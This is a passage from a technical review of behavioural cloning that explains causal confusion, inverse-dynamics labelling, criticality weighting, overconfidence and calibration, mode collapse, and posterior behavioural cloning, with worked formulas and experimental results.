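Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to only 56% in regular traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving.

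If nobody knows which input is misleading, the robot can find out by acting. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then ran it with different subsets and used the rewards to choose among them. This took tens of episodes on the simpler tasks and recovered most of the lost performance. The method works much worse when each input mixes useful and misleading information, as raw pixels do, so images need an extra processing step first. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs no rewards. It varies the starting state to identify inputs that the policy should ignore, but tests this only on two simple control tasks.

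Other methods use only the recordings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) reduced repetition in all six test environments and raised the average reward of a simulated walker from 592 to 1,296. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) instead gives more weight to the moments when the expert's action is hard to predict from earlier actions.

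*Game-TARS* uses a simpler rule that halves an example's weight with each repetition:

$$\omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

Here $k_t$ is 1 for a new action, 2 for its first repetition, and so on. The weights in a run add up to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots$, so holding down a key counts for at most two examples, however long the player holds it. In a run of ten identical actions, the first one's share of the weight rises from 10% to about 50%. The rule gives the most weight to whichever action is new at that moment, whether clicking or walking, unlike a weight for each type of action.

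*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews these failures, which now include robots that ignore their instructions and choose actions based on the camera angle. It notes that no remedy for one kind of failure has been shown to work on another.

### Actions that vanish from the labels

Videos show what an expert did but usually not which buttons or motor commands the expert used. *Cloning from observation* estimates these missing actions with an *inverse dynamics model*, which takes two successive states and predicts the action that led from the first to the second. The policy then trains on the predicted actions as if they had been recorded.

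In BCO, a 2018 method by Torabi and colleagues, the robot first acts at random to collect examples with known actions, and the inverse model trains on these. The inverse model then labels the expert's recordings with actions, and a policy trains on the labelled recordings. The policy acts in the environment, its rollouts become the new training data for the inverse model, and the cycle repeats.

This can turn a rare action into a missing one. Suppose the first policy in the key-and-door task never opens the door. Its rollouts contain no openings, so the retrained inverse model has no examples of opening and labels the expert's 100 openings as other actions. The next policy can't learn to open the door, although every video shows it.

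Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, observed this in small mazes. The route ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the expert mostly went south and east. After two rounds of BCO, the inverse model had stopped predicting north and west, and the policy looped in mazes that needed those moves.

Their method, ABCO, retrains the inverse model on a mixture of random actions and the policy's successful rollouts. If the policy solves 30% of its mazes, 30% of the mixture comes from those successes and 70% from the random actions, which include every direction. ABCO also adds self-attention, a network component that helps relate distant parts of an image. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the results were:

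| Maze size | BCO | ABCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 5 × 5 | −0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 × 10 | −0.42 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came from the mixture. In the 5 × 5 maze, the mixture without self-attention scored 0.72, while self-attention without the mixture scored −0.42. Including failed rollouts reduced the full method's score from 0.96 to 0.76. But ordinary cloning with the expert's true actions scored −0.92 in the same maze, so missing labels can't be the only reason for low scores. The random actions may also have helped the network learn about mazes in general.

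Larger projects have avoided the loop by training the inverse model on real players. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes how an earlier *Minecraft* project, VPT, trained an inverse model on labelled play and used it to label online videos. According to *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), this added 70,000 hours of web video to about 2,000 hours of other recordings. The inverse model doesn't depend on the clone's rollouts, so an action can't disappear just because the clone stopped using it, but an action that is rare in the labelled play can still be mislabelled.

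*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reduces the guesswork by using videos that show the player's inputs on screen. A model reads the buttons from this display, which produced 40,000 hours of labelled play from more than 1,000 games. The display shows a button press even when the press has no visible effect in the game.

### Weighting by the cost of an error

Frequency says little about how much a mistake matters. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, weight each recorded state by its *criticality*, which measures how much a small error there could increase the risk of failure. Let $F(s,a)$ be a score for taking action $a$ in state $s$, with higher values meaning that failure is more likely. The criticality of a state is

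$$C(s) = \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} F(s,\, \pi^*(s) + \delta) - F(s,\, \pi^*(s))$$

where $\pi^*(s)$ is the expert's action and $\delta$ is a disturbance no larger than $\epsilon$. The idea is close to the recoverability parameter $\mu$, but $\mu$ is a single number for the worst mistake in the whole task, while $C$ has a value for each state and considers only small errors.

To estimate it, Ciftci and colleagues train an ordinary clone and then freeze it. A second network adds small disturbances to the clone's actions and uses reinforcement learning to find which ones make the clone fail. During this training, a third network learns the score $F$. They then train a new clone on the same demonstrations, sampling critical states more often.

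In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, criticality peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. The robot makes ordinary small movements at that moment, so giving extra weight to rare actions, such as closing the gripper, would miss them. Simple substitutes for criticality also failed. Weighting states by how close the gripper was to the object reduced average success on four simulated tasks from 48.5% to 2.0%, while weighting them by criticality raised it to 61.5%.

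| Task | Ordinary cloning | Weighted by criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 68% | 91% |
| Hammering a nail, simulated | 61% | 83% |
| Turning a tap, simulated | 39% | 47% |
| Inserting a peg, simulated | 26% | 25% |
| Stacking cubes, real robot | 56% | 76% |
| Hanging a roll of tape, real robot | 56% | 88% |

The simulated figures come from 100 rollouts each and the real ones from only 25, so the gain in stacking real cubes is five more successes. The method also needs practice in the environment, including deliberate failures. On the real robot, this took 50 attempts for the cubes and 150 for the tape. With the same number of attempts, a method that used reinforcement learning to directly correct the clone reached 60% on the cubes and 4% on the tape. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that ways to fail at a task are easier to find by trial and error than ways to do it better.

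Criticality weighting helps little when the ordinary clone's errors are not concentrated in critical states. This was the case in the peg task, where success stayed about the same. In cube stacking, the clone made larger errors in the more critical states, and the weighting reduced them.

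## How a cloned policy becomes overconfident

A cloned policy is *overconfident* when it gives an action more probability than the evidence supports. A probability close to 1 can be justified, as it is for picking up the key in the grid, which the expert did in all 100 demonstrations. Overconfidence can arise even in a simple table of counts.

### Certainty from a single observation

Suppose the demonstrations pass only once through a cell where the robot can move in four directions, and the expert moves east. The counting policy gives east a probability of 1, although an expert who goes east only half the time could have produced the same recording.

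The alternative is to average over all the policies that could have produced the data. Start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible set of four probabilities as equally plausible. Then weight each set by the probability it gives to the observation. If $p$ is the probability of going east, the weight is $p$, and the average becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \frac{1/10}{1/4} = \frac{2}{5}$$

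The other three directions share the remaining 3/5, so each gets 1/5. Wagenmaker and colleagues, who base their posterior behavioural cloning on this average, give the general formula:

$$\hat{\pi}^{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

They also point out that under the same prior, the counting policy is the most probable policy. The two methods therefore use the same data and assumptions, but counting keeps only the best-fitting policy, while averaging also includes those that fit almost as well. The difference shrinks with more data. If the expert goes east on all of ten visits, the average gives east 79%, and after 100 such visits it gives 97%.

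The figure of 2/5 depends on the prior, and under a uniform prior a perfectly consistent expert is no more likely than any other. If we instead assume a 50% chance that the expert always takes the same action in this cell, with each direction equally likely, and a 50% chance that the uniform prior applies, the probability of east is 70% after one observation of east and 99.7% after ten. Knowing that experts are usually consistent can therefore justify high confidence from little data, but only a prior that rules out inconsistent experts would justify a probability of 1 after one visit.

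Low entropy can even be a deliberate goal. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) considers people who all mean to teach the same thing but make mistakes, such as hitting an air-hockey puck off-centre. The spread in their actions is then partly noise, which the policy shouldn't copy. The paper's method, Counter-BC, lets training replace each recorded action with a nearby one and looks for the policy with the lowest entropy that these changes allow. Allowing larger changes gives a simpler policy that may stray further from the demonstrations. Counter-BC outperformed earlier methods on data from 20 people, but it depends on the teachers having one intention. If half of them meant to pass the pillar on the north side and half on the south, the variation would reflect what they intended.

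### Why training keeps raising the winning score

A neural network usually produces a score $v_a$ for each action, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_b e^{v_b}}$$

If the expert took action $a^*$, the log loss is $-v_{a^*} + \log \sum_b e^{v_b}$. Differentiating with respect to each score gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_a} = \pi(a \mid s) - y_a$$

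where the label $y_a$ is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other. The gradient is simply the predicted probability minus the label. With four equal scores, it is −0.75 for the expert's action and 0.25 for each of the others. Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so the expert's action gains and the rest lose. At a probability of 0.99 the gradient for the expert's action is −0.01, which is a weaker push in the same direction.

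When the expert takes different actions in the same state, their gradients can cancel out. If the expert steps north nine times and south once at the pillar, the average gradient is zero when the policy gives north a probability of 0.9. If the expert always steps north there, the gradient is zero only at a probability of 1. No finite scores can produce that probability, so training keeps raising the policy's confidence in north.

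Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show how this happens in linear models that can classify every training example correctly. No finite weights minimise the loss. Under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the weights grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps $t$, and the loss falls as $1/t$. Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence therefore takes about ten times as many steps. On new data, any example that the model still gets wrong adds more to the loss as the scores grow, so the loss on held-out examples can rise while accuracy improves.

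A perfect fit is easier when the inputs are camera images. Ten recordings at the pillar become ten different images, each with one label. A large network can fit all ten by linking the southern step to an accidental detail, such as a shadow. It then learns to be certain of the action for each image, rather than learning that the choice at the pillar is split nine to one.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem to wide attention. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels of confidence. On a set of images in 100 categories, an old five-layer network was well calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can reduce the loss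 further only by making the network more confident. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them rose. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

Later networks did not all follow this pattern. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained why. They suggest that architecture strongly affects calibration. The loss pushes networks towards certainty, but how certain they become on new inputs depends on the network.

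The probability a cloned policy assigns to an action estimates how often the expert would take it, not how likely the action is to work. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that a robot can remain confident in its actions after a missed grasp, because imitation does not explicitly teach a policy whether its behaviour will succeed. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compared robots' confidence with their success at whole tasks and also found miscalibration.

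### Confidence far from the demonstrations

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network eventually becomes more certain as its input moves away from the training data. A cautious policy would become less certain as the robot left familiar states. ReLU networks are made of units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

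As an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. Each score then changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases without limit. For almost every $x$, the softmax probability of one action therefore approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two scores have the same slopes within a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

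For example, suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and the difference between their scores is half the robot's distance from the centre line in metres. At two metres, the edge of the demonstrations, the policy is 73% confident. At ten metres it is 99.3% confident, even though it was trained on no data from there.

Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit, as a position or speed might. Pixel values have a fixed range, so it doesn't directly apply to images. Some models also behave differently. Networks built from *radial basis functions*, which respond only to inputs near stored examples, give almost equal probabilities far from their data.

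Ordinary networks trained on images and text often become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions tended to move towards the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For log loss, that answer is the overall frequency of each label. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the parts of the network that do not depend on the input had more influence on the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to mislead the network.

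Predictions that match the overall frequencies are very uncertain when a dataset has many equally common categories, but recorded actions are often much less balanced. In the key-and-door task, when the policy falls back on the overall frequencies, as it does with a blank camera image, it puts 90% of its probability on moves.

Robot policies that generate whole movements can fall back on copying recorded ones. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup, using one demonstration at each of 30 positions and leaving a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it through the empty square and out of the camera's view, and added distractions, including pictures of a cat and a dog. They measured copying with a score that is 1 when the robot exactly repeats a recorded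 movement and 0.5 when its movement is halfway between the two nearest recordings.

In every test the robot almost exactly repeated a recorded movement. When the images were unfamiliar, it mostly repeated the same one or two. The score measures only resemblance to a recorded movement, so a high score does not mean the movement was useful. He et al. argue that memorisation helps when demonstrations are scarce, since repeating a good movement and then looking again can be enough to grasp a cup. They expect policies trained on much more data to generalise better. But with 30 demonstrations, nothing in the policy's output indicated that the input was an image of a cat.

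All these experiments use inputs that look different from the training data. The locked door may look almost the same with or without the key, so a network that is less confident on unfamiliar images could still assign nearly all its probability to opening the door.

### Several valid actions

Overconfidence can also occur in states with plenty of data, if the expert uses more than one good action and the policy can't represent the choice. Suppose half the demonstrations steer 30 degrees left around a pillar and half steer 30 degrees right. Squared error for a single predicted angle $a$ is

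$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-30)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+30)^2$$

Suppose experts avoid a pillar by steering 30 degrees left half the time and 30 degrees right the other half. If a policy always outputs one angle $a$, its mean squared error is $a^2 + 900$. The derivative is $2a$, so the minimum is at zero, and the robot drives straight into the pillar. With a nine-to-one split, the minimum is at 24 degrees towards the more common side, and the robot may still clip the pillar. A policy that outputs a bell curve around one angle has the same problem, because the best centre for the curve is also the average. Log loss over a list of separate actions avoids this, since the policy can give each side its own probability.

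*Mode collapse* is a different error, in which the policy learns just one of the valid actions, such as always passing the pillar on the left.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) analyses two types of policy that are supposed to preserve such choices. It defines a *mode* as a group of valid actions clearly separated from the other groups.

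The first type is a *latent-variable policy*. During training, an encoder network takes the state and the expert's action and produces a code $Z$, and a decoder network learns to reproduce the action from the state and the code. The code can therefore record whether the expert went left or right. In a rollout there is no expert action to encode, so the policy draws a code at random from a *prior*, a distribution that depends only on the state. To keep the two kinds of code similar, training also penalises the difference between the encoder's output and the prior, with weight $\beta$.

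If this penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about the action, and the decoder can no longer tell left from right. Let $I$ be the average information that the code carries about the action beyond what the state already reveals. If each state has $K$ equally likely modes and the decoder picks the wrong mode with probability $\rho$, which must be no worse than guessing, then

$$I \ge \log K - H_b(\rho) - \rho \log(K-1)$$

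where $H_b(\rho)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Perfect recovery of two modes takes at least 0.69 units of information, and 10% errors reduce this to 0.37. For 16 modes, perfect recovery takes 2.77.

The penalty also sets an upper limit. A policy could ignore the code completely and pay no penalty, and its loss would then be some number $C$. The trained policy minimises the total loss, so it can't do worse than $C$. Since the information is never more than the penalty before weighting, and the rest of the loss is never negative, it follows that

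$$I \le \frac{C}{\beta}$$

To keep two modes with 10% errors, $\beta$ therefore has to be at most about $2.7C$. Even then, training may find a policy that uses only one mode. Datres and colleagues note that ACT, a 2023 robot policy of this type, has a default $\beta$ of 10, which they consider likely to produce single-mode policies.

A looser penalty can avoid the conflict by comparing the prior with the codes for all actions combined, which lets the codes for left and right stay separate. But the prior has to produce codes from both groups, and a code that falls between them may lead to an invalid action.

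### The smoothness limit on diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion and flow policies, which transform random noise into an action, have no such code. If the transformation is continuous and some noise leads to a left turn and some to a right turn, some noise in between must lead to an action in the middle. These invalid actions are rare only if the transformation switches very quickly from one side to the other as the noise changes.

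The *Lipschitz constant* $L$ measures how quickly the transformation can change. It is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two actions to the distance between the noise values that produced them. If the nearest modes are a distance $\Delta$ apart, the noise values that map into the gap between them span a width of at least $\Delta/L$. For one-dimensional noise from a standard bell curve and two equally likely modes, about $0.4\,\Delta/L$ of the probability falls in the gap when this width is small. Keeping that probability below 1% requires $L$ to be at least about 40 times $\Delta$.

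Datres and colleagues prove a more general limit on $N_\tau$, the number of modes that each have a probability above $\tau$:

$$N_\tau \le 1 + \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)| + 1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau} \cdot \frac{L}{\Delta}$$

$\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $\tau$ of the probability below it. Methods that stabilise training by making a network smoother reduce $L$, so they may also remove modes. However, the limit is loose because the factor in front of $L/\Delta$ is large. For $\tau = 0.01$ it is about 545, so even 16 modes require an $L/\Delta$ of only 0.028.

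To test these ideas, Datres and colleagues built four navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. The policy saw one image at the start and had to predict all 60 steps. A policy that predicted a single route averaged the demonstrations and failed every time. For latent-variable policies, increasing $\beta$ removed the information about the route, and success fell towards zero even when the encoder had seen the expert's actions. The flow policy had these results:

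| Task | Valid routes | Measured $L/\Delta$ | Invalid share between routes | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The flow policy's main problem was producing too many paths that belonged to no route, rather than missing modes, since it found all 16 routes in the radial task and 15 in the corridor. All the measured ratios are far above 0.028, so the limit on the number of modes explains little of the difference, and the share of invalid paths explains more. The tasks differ in more than smoothness, so the table shows an association and not the effect of changing $L$ alone.

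### How often robot data contain a choice

Datres and colleagues also estimated how many modes the data in common robot benchmarks contain. They took states that were close together, grouped the movements that followed, and counted the groups. On the navigation tasks, the count nearly matched the correct number of routes. On five simulated benchmarks, including Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World, the average count was between 1.00 and 1.23, although researchers have used these benchmarks to evaluate policies designed for multiple modes. Policies that predict a single movement remained competitive on these benchmarks.

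The average number of modes can be close to one even when a few states offer an important choice. If one state in 20 has two modes and the rest have one, the average is 1.05. But single-movement policies do well on these benchmarks, which suggests that such states cause few failures there. It is not yet known whether large collections of real robot data contain more choices.

A surgical robot that learned two ways of grasping tissue was a clearer case. The estimated number of modes was 1.47 for sequences of ten actions and 2.27 for sequences of 30, close to the true number of two. The single-movement policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. A latent-variable policy that had collapsed to one grasp still succeeded 85% of the time, so it could often do without the other.

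### Label smoothing and entropy penalties

The simplest remedies for overconfidence change the training loss so that certainty no longer pays. *Label smoothing* replaces the label of 1 for the expert's action with a slightly smaller number and gives the remainder to all actions equally. With a smoothing strength $\alpha$ and $A$ actions, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_a} = \pi(a \mid s) - \left[(1-\alpha)\,y_a + \frac{\alpha}{A}\right]$$

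For $\alpha = 0.1$ and the grid's six actions, the gradient is zero when the policy assigns a probability of 0.917 to the expert's action and 0.017 to each of the others, so the scores can stop growing at that point.

An *entropy penalty* subtracts $\lambda \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ from the loss, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across options. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) found that both this penalty and label smoothing improved results in image classification, speech recognition and several language tasks. Both methods push the policy towards equal probabilities, but they measure the distance from equality in opposite directions. As a result, label smoothing does not allow any option to have a probability of zero, as Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) prove in *Generalized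 Entropy Regularization*.

Neither method takes account of how much data a state has. In a table, every visit to a state adds the same smoothed label or the same penalty, so if the expert always does the same thing there, the best probability doesn't depend on the number of visits. For six actions, the probabilities of the expert's action are:

| Visits, all with the same action | Counting | Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Entropy penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Average over policies, uniform prior |
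|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 29% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 69% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 95% |

Compared with the average in the last column, label smoothing leaves the policy far too confident after one visit and slightly too cautious after 100. At 92% per step, a robot that samples its actions would match the expert at every step in only about 18% of 20-step episodes. Smoothing a table makes no difference to a robot that always takes the most likely action, because it does not change which action that is. In *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) raise a similar objection to a related imitation method that maximises entropy. When there are many actions, that method can put a noticeable share of the probability on ones the expert would never take. Their alternative can give those actions a probability of exactly zero.

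In a neural network, smoothing can even make it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, compare its gradient with that of ordinary log loss. Smoothing adds a downward push on the highest score of

$$\alpha\left(P_{\text{correct}} - \frac{1}{A}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{correct}}$ is the true probability that the prediction is right. Suppose a policy with six actions is 90% confident in two states, but is right 90% of the time in one and only 50% in the other. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is 0.073 in the first state and 0.033 in the second, so the justified confidence falls more than the unjustified confidence.

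Xia and colleagues tested this by training networks on photographs and evaluating them on a mixture of photographs and unfamiliar sketches. They kept the most confident 10% of predictions. Among the sketches in this group, the error rate rose from 6.4% without smoothing to 17.8% with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 27.4% with $\alpha = 0.3$, even though smoothing improved accuracy over all the images together. Rescaling the scores after training largely repaired the confidence ranking on ordinary test images. The experiments are on image classification, so the size of the effect in action policies is unknown.

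Guo and colleagues' preferred remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It can correct a network that is too confident on average, but it makes the same adjustment everywhere. Held-out data from the expert's demonstrations also contain none of the states that only the clone reaches. Hein and colleagues point out that no fixed temperature stops a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the data, because the gap between the scores keeps growing.

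Like ordinary log loss, the smoothed loss and the entropy penalty have no term for a state that no demonstration visits. A network may still become less certain there, but nothing in the training requires it to. Hein and colleagues add such terms by training the network to give equal probabilities for generated images of random noise, which also reduced its confidence on real images from unrelated datasets. A robot's training would need images that resemble the states missing from its demonstrations. Random noise doesn't resemble a locked door, and an image of the door without the key would help only if someone already knew that the demonstrations lacked that situation.

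## What overconfidence adds to a gap in the data

Suppose the robot arrives at the locked door with the key, but someone has repainted the door and it now looks like nothing in the recordings. The policy falls back on how often the expert took each action overall, which gives opening a probability of 5%. Suppose also that wrong actions do no harm and leave the robot standing at the door. If the robot samples its actions, the probability that it opens the door within 20 tries is

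$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Now suppose the network is nearly certain that the robot should move, and gives opening the door a probability of one in a million. With twenty tries per episode, the robot then opens the door in about one episode in 50,000. The same demonstrations were missing from both policies' training data, and a move is the most likely action under both, so a test that only checked whether the most likely action matched the expert's would score them equally.

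A robot that always takes the most likely action gets no benefit from the 5%. It keeps stepping forward and bumping into the door until the episode ends.

### How much of the harm comes from the gap alone

In a state where the recordings contain no information about which of six actions is right, a well-calibrated policy gives each action a probability of one sixth. An overconfident policy puts all the probability on one action, which is right by luck one time in six. Both policies therefore succeed on the first try 17% of the time.

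If a wrong action ends the episode, as in Rajaraman and colleagues' environment with the dead end, there is no second try. The calibrated and overconfident policies then do equally badly because the gap causes all the damage, and only more information, such as another demonstration, can help. If wrong actions are harmless, the calibrated policy wastes a few tries but finds the right action within 20 tries 97% of the time. The overconfident policy usually keeps failing and succeeds only 17% of the time.

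Making every policy less certain would cause failures even where the data has no gaps. Suppose a robot has to walk along a ledge for 20 steps, and its policy has learned the right action at every step from the demonstrations. If random actions replace 5% of the policy's choices, only $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, of episodes will have no random action. One in six random actions happens to be right, so 43% of episodes will have no wrong action. The robot will fall off the ledge in the other 57%.

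The same noise helps little at the repainted door. If it is added to the policy that assigns nearly all its probability to moving, the robot has a 0.8% chance of opening the door at each step, or 15% over 20 tries. To keep 95% of the ledge episodes free of random actions, the noise would have to fall to 0.26% per step, and the robot would then open the door less than 1% of the time. No single level of noise suits both places. The policy should be uncertain at the door but certain on the ledge, because it has evidence only about the ledge.

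### What reinforcement learning can't reward

Overconfidence is more costly if reinforcement learning comes next, because an action that never occurs in the policy's rollouts can't earn a reward.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for language models, is a clear example. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, set out the calculation. The algorithm makes several attempts at the same task and scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

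$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides nothing to learn from. With eight 20-step attempts at the repainted door, all eight fail 0.03% of the time if the probability of opening it at each step is 5%, and 99.98% of the time if that probability is one in a million.

Even a lucky success raises an action's probability only a little, because the algorithm also limits how much one update can change it. If each update can raise the probability by at most 20% of its current value, an action needs about 60 successful updates to get from one in a million to 5%. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on expert answers therefore keeps later training close to those answers, because it makes all other answers less likely and the limit slows any recovery. This overstates the problem when the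 data contain several different answers to the same prompt, since log loss then keeps some probability on each of them. A network also shares its parameters across states, so practice opening other doors could make it more likely to open this one.

### Demonstrator action coverage

Wagenmaker and colleagues turn the need to try the right actions into a definition. A policy $\pi$ has *demonstrator action coverage* with parameter $\gamma > 0$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$ at every step,

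$$\pi(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. If the expert passes the pillar on the south side 10% of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the policy has to do so at least 2% of the time. It may then need up to $1/\gamma = 5$ times as many tries as the expert to produce that action. Coverage doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will succeed, but in some tasks learning can't even match the expert without it.

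The proof that cloning can fail this test uses two tasks, each with one state, one step and three actions. In one task, the second action earns 1 and the first and third earn nothing. The other task swaps the rewards of the second and third actions. The expert takes the first action with probability $1-4\epsilon$ and each of the others with probability $2\epsilon$.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, five demonstrations have an 82% chance of containing only the first action. The counting policy then assigns zero probability to the other two, so it gets no reward, and neither does any other policy restricted to the actions it uses. The expert gets 0.02 on average and the best policy gets 1. The clone's rollouts are identical in the two tasks, so even a million of them wouldn't reveal which action gives the reward. A learner that relies on them loses at least half the available reward, on average, in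 one of the two tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon$ up to 1/8, cloning from fewer than $1/(20\epsilon)$ demonstrations has at least a 50% chance of excluding every policy within $\epsilon$ of the expert.

The missing demonstrations alone don't cause this. Given the same five recordings, the average over policies from the previous section assigns each unrecorded action a probability of 1/8. Twenty rollouts would then have a 93% chance of including the rewarded action at least once.

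The example only works if the expert rarely does the right thing. A table loses coverage only in states where the expert's actions vary and the recordings are few. One visit is enough to copy a consistent expert, and in unvisited states the table gives every action equal probability. A neural network can also lose coverage in states the expert never visited, as at the repainted door.

### The price of uniform noise

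Adding random actions everywhere restores coverage, but Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the ledge problem limits how much this helps. In their example, half the episodes start on a path where one wrong action loses the reward. The rest start in one of many other states, each about half as common as the one before, where the expert takes each of two actions half the time, although one is slightly better. The recordings have at least a 9% chance of including exactly one visit to one of the rare states, in which the expert takes the worse action.

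Only the noise can then produce the better action, but to preserve cloning's guarantee on lost reward, the share of random actions has to shrink roughly as $\log n / n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of tries needed to find the missing action therefore grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset. This result describes a trend more than it describes a typical robot project, because even with the shortest horizon the theorem allows, two steps, its limit on $\gamma$ only starts to bind at about 25,000 demonstrations.

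### Posterior behavioural cloning

Wagenmaker and colleagues' alternative, *posterior behavioural cloning* or PostBC, adds randomness in proportion to the uncertainty about the expert. In a table, it mixes the counting policy with the average over policies:

$$\hat{\pi}^{\text{pt}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)} + \alpha\,\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\max\{A,\ H,\ \log(Hn)\}}$$

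States with no visits keep equal probabilities. In the key-and-door task, with six actions, 20 steps and 100 demonstrations, $\alpha$ is 5%. After one visit to a state, the five unrecorded actions together get a probability of 3.6%. After 100 identical visits they get 0.24%, which is about as much randomness as the ledge allows. (When there are few actions, the proof uses a somewhat stronger smoothing than this.)

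The expected loss of reward has the same upper bound as for ordinary cloning, up to a constant factor. Coverage is much better than with uniform noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, producing one of the expert's rarer actions takes about $A+H$ times as many tries as the expert would need (26 times for the grid), however large the dataset is.

The extra randomness does little harm in the worst case because most of it is in states where the clone may be wrong anyway. But it does make the clone worse in recorded states where the expert always takes the same action.

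A better method could not get much more coverage for the same loss. Wagenmaker and colleagues consider experts who nearly always take the only action that earns a reward. Each expert also has a different alternative action, which it takes about once in $2n$ episodes. The recordings often omit this alternative, so the learner has to divide a small amount of probability among all the candidates. As a result, no method that keeps cloning's guarantee can achieve a $\gamma$ above about $\log n / A$.

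Robots with continuous actions and camera images can't count visits, so the practical version estimates uncertainty from disagreement between networks:

1. Make many copies of the dataset by drawing demonstrations, or single state-action pairs, at random with replacement. Each copy repeats some examples and omits others.
2. Train a simple network on each copy to predict the expert's action.
3. For each recorded state, measure how widely the networks' predictions spread.
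4. Train the final policy, a diffusion model, on the original demonstrations, but add random noise with the same spread to each recorded action.

The justification comes from a simple case in which the expert's actions follow a bell curve with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown average. With a standard bell curve as the prior, the variance of the estimated average after $n$ observations is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n)$. For $\sigma = 1$, this variance falls from 0.5 after one observation to 0.01 after 99. Training on slightly disturbed data reproduces this spread when the variances are known, but only approximates it with real networks.

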